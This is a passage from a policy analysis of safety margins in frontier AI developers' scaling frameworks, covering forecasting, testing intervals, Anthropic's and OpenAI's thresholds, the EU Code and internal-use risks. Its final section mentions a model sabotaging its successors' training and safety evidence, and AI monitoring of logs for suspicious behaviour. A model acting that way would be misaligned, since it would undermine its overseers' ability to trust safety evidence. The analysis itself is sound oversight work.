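Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to choose that point. Its 2023 policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that passed half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. A year later, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint for more testing because it had concluded that abilities at that level didn't need the stronger safeguards. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was about 12 hours, didn't cross its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective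 than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could link a model's test results to harm from hacking. The developer first describes a possible harm, such as a technical non-expert using the model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. It then chooses proxy tasks, such as hacking competitions, and uses expert opinion or experiments to show that success at them is a strong sign of the real ability. Finally, it tests whether the model lets a less skilled attacker match a more skilled one. The developer could time skilled people on the proxy tasks to get a threshold in hours, but that threshold would be only as reliable as the tasks are as a measure of real hacking ability.

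Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. They argue that attaching test scores to a numerical risk limit would suggest more rigour than exists. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which a one-in-ten-million annual chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable, and no task horizon can be converted into such a figure. Goemans and colleagues' objection also applies to the 40-hour threshold. The formula is still useful for comparing two testing schedules, because the unknown threshold affects both in the same way.

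### Anthropic's sixfold buffer and its replacement

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained an explicit safety margin. It measured progress in effective compute, the amount of training compute that would have produced the same improvement without better training methods. The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from post-training and tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

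With a fourfold interval, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 to cover errors in the tests, better elicitation, and training that continues during testing, which seems thin. This margin can't be compared directly with the twofold error above, because effective compute and task horizons are different scales. Ho and colleagues' rough conversion equates sixfold compute with about six and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

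In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months because, it said, frequent deadlines had pushed teams to rush their tests instead of improving them. It admitted that its evaluations in one domain had never been designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied instead on rough predictions, which it thought posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly. The May 2025 version still required only informal forecasts and described forecasting as an open research question.

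A comprehensive rewrite followed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of July, has no fixed compute interval and no numerical buffer. Anthropic instead promises to publish:

- a Risk Report every three to six months
- a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed
- an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

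These are mainly duties to explain decisions, and they don't set how far below a threshold a model must stay. One of the thresholds still uses forecasting. Anthropic would treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observed or expected progress at twice the previous rate and AI was plausibly a large part of the cause. The company says this threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

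The change also affects how far a developer can rely on pausing instead of keeping a safety margin. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It now commits to delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others. It argues that if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones could take the lead. That may be right, but a developer that might not pause needs a larger margin.

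### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them during development as well. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these requirements may change.

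Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are closer to the formula. The gap between the warning level and the threshold is a safety margin, but the public can't check its size without knowing the expected growth and measurement error used to set it.

The EU Code of Practice explicitly requires a safety margin (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the final text). Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using a model. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for several sources of uncertainty, such as capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards being bypassed.

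The first three examples correspond closely to the factors in the formula, and a developer could show its past accuracy with a backtest. The formula has no factor for safeguard failure because it covers only the period before a model reaches the threshold. A developer would have to assess the safeguards separately.

The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. METR's template for companies writing a framework under the Code refers only to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must define measurable tiers in advance, so that they can't relax the criteria just before a release. Likewise, a developer that fixes its three factors before testing can't shrink them to fit the result.

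### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber classifications in 2026 show how quickly a safety margin can run out. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, according to the model's system card. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, and that it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

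A forecast made in February would have been useful only if it predicted when OpenAI could no longer argue that a model was below the Critical level. With Astra, that happened 183 days after the GPT-5.3-Codex release, and the margin ended then, although the formal classification came at 208 days. The forecast also had to include unreleased models, since the Critical level requires safeguards during development.

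If being unprepared is 19 times as bad as preparing needlessly, a 5% chance of reaching Critical is enough to justify preparing. A February forecast with a central estimate of September 2027 could therefore have been good enough, provided that its stated range allowed at least a 5% chance of reaching Critical by August 2026.

The forecaster would also have needed to know how far GPT-5.3-Codex was below the Critical threshold. Over 183 days, with a twofold measurement error, the required margin is a factor of 3.7 with a 207-day doubling time and 5.7 with a four-month doubling time. If the model was actually a factor of five below Critical, for example, the forecast would have given a warning only with the four-month doubling time. No public measurement gives the model's distance from Critical, and it is harder to guess because the label in February was precautionary, so the model may have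 been below even the High threshold.

Even a perfect forecast in February would have been too late for safeguards that take nine months to build. To have them ready by 7 August, a developer would have had to start in early November 2025, three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It would have needed to plan for Critical while its models were still below High. This is one unusually fast case, so it doesn't show that seven months is typical.

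### Ways to shorten the gap

Developers can rely less on long forecasts by testing during training, though the timing of the tests matters more than their number. Suppose a training run takes four months at constant speed and the developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute. The last test before the end comes after one month, when the run has used a quarter of its compute, and the model then trains for three months without another test. Testing after every twofold increase shortens that gap to two months. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested that higher risks might call for twofold intervals.

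Partly trained models are also awkward to test. They haven't been through all of their post-training, and Anthropic warned that their performance may not rise steadily with compute. The developer can fine-tune a copy before each test, but this takes time and may still understate what the finished model will do. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes combining forecasts with such tests. Under its licensing scheme, a developer would submit estimates of how capabilities will progress in order to get permission to train, and tests at checkpoints would help to show how predictable the run is. If early results didn't match the forecast, that could justify closer testing for the rest of the run.

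Staged release helps in a different way, by letting the developer learn what a small group of skilled users can get out of a model before everyone has access. For example, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers Astra's full cyber capabilities. Staged release can replace some of the guesswork about elicitation with evidence, but it doesn't protect against theft. A developer also can't reverse a release after publishing the model's weights, which is why Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight.

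The third option is to build the safeguards for the next threshold before any model comes near it. In the 40-hour example, this would cut the required margin from 19 to 4. The developer would pay for some safeguards before it needs them, but it could avoid both a long forecast and a pause.

It is hard to know what to build for future models. Anthropic found that listing specific controls was too rigid, and now instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic guessed that security for a later safety level would need new research and several years of planning. A developer still needs a long-range forecast for such work, though a rough one may be enough to decide when to begin. Anthropic now publishes goals for this preparation in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that they are not hard commitments.

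### Use inside the laboratory

Critics of relying on measurement object that a model can do harm before its tests finish. During the evaluation, a developer's staff may already use an early version to write code or run experiments, and someone could steal it or an employee could misuse it. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic adds the possibility of sabotage by the model itself. The company considers this most relevant, in the near term, to systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work, because those systems could affect how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe.

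One reply is to treat internal use as a kind of release and test the model first. This would close much of the gap, but the developer would have to wait before using its best model in its own research, and a rival that didn't wait would gain an advantage. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce the rule. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, first among the main challenges for its licensing scheme, and recommends involving regulators from early in development.

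Another reply is to allow internal use under tight controls. Anthropic currently plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour. Such monitoring can limit the damage if someone acts quickly on an alarm. The 30-day analysis of a riskier internal model can't limit the damage by itself, because the company may already be using the model when the 30 days begin.

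Neither reply fully covers the tests themselves. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, testers have to give it tools and something to attack, so the first serious test is also the first dangerous use. The developer must choose the containment for that test before it has any results for the finished model. It can use scores from earlier checkpoints, but it must still forecast how much the model has improved since then, and it should make the containment strong enough for the upper bound of that forecast.
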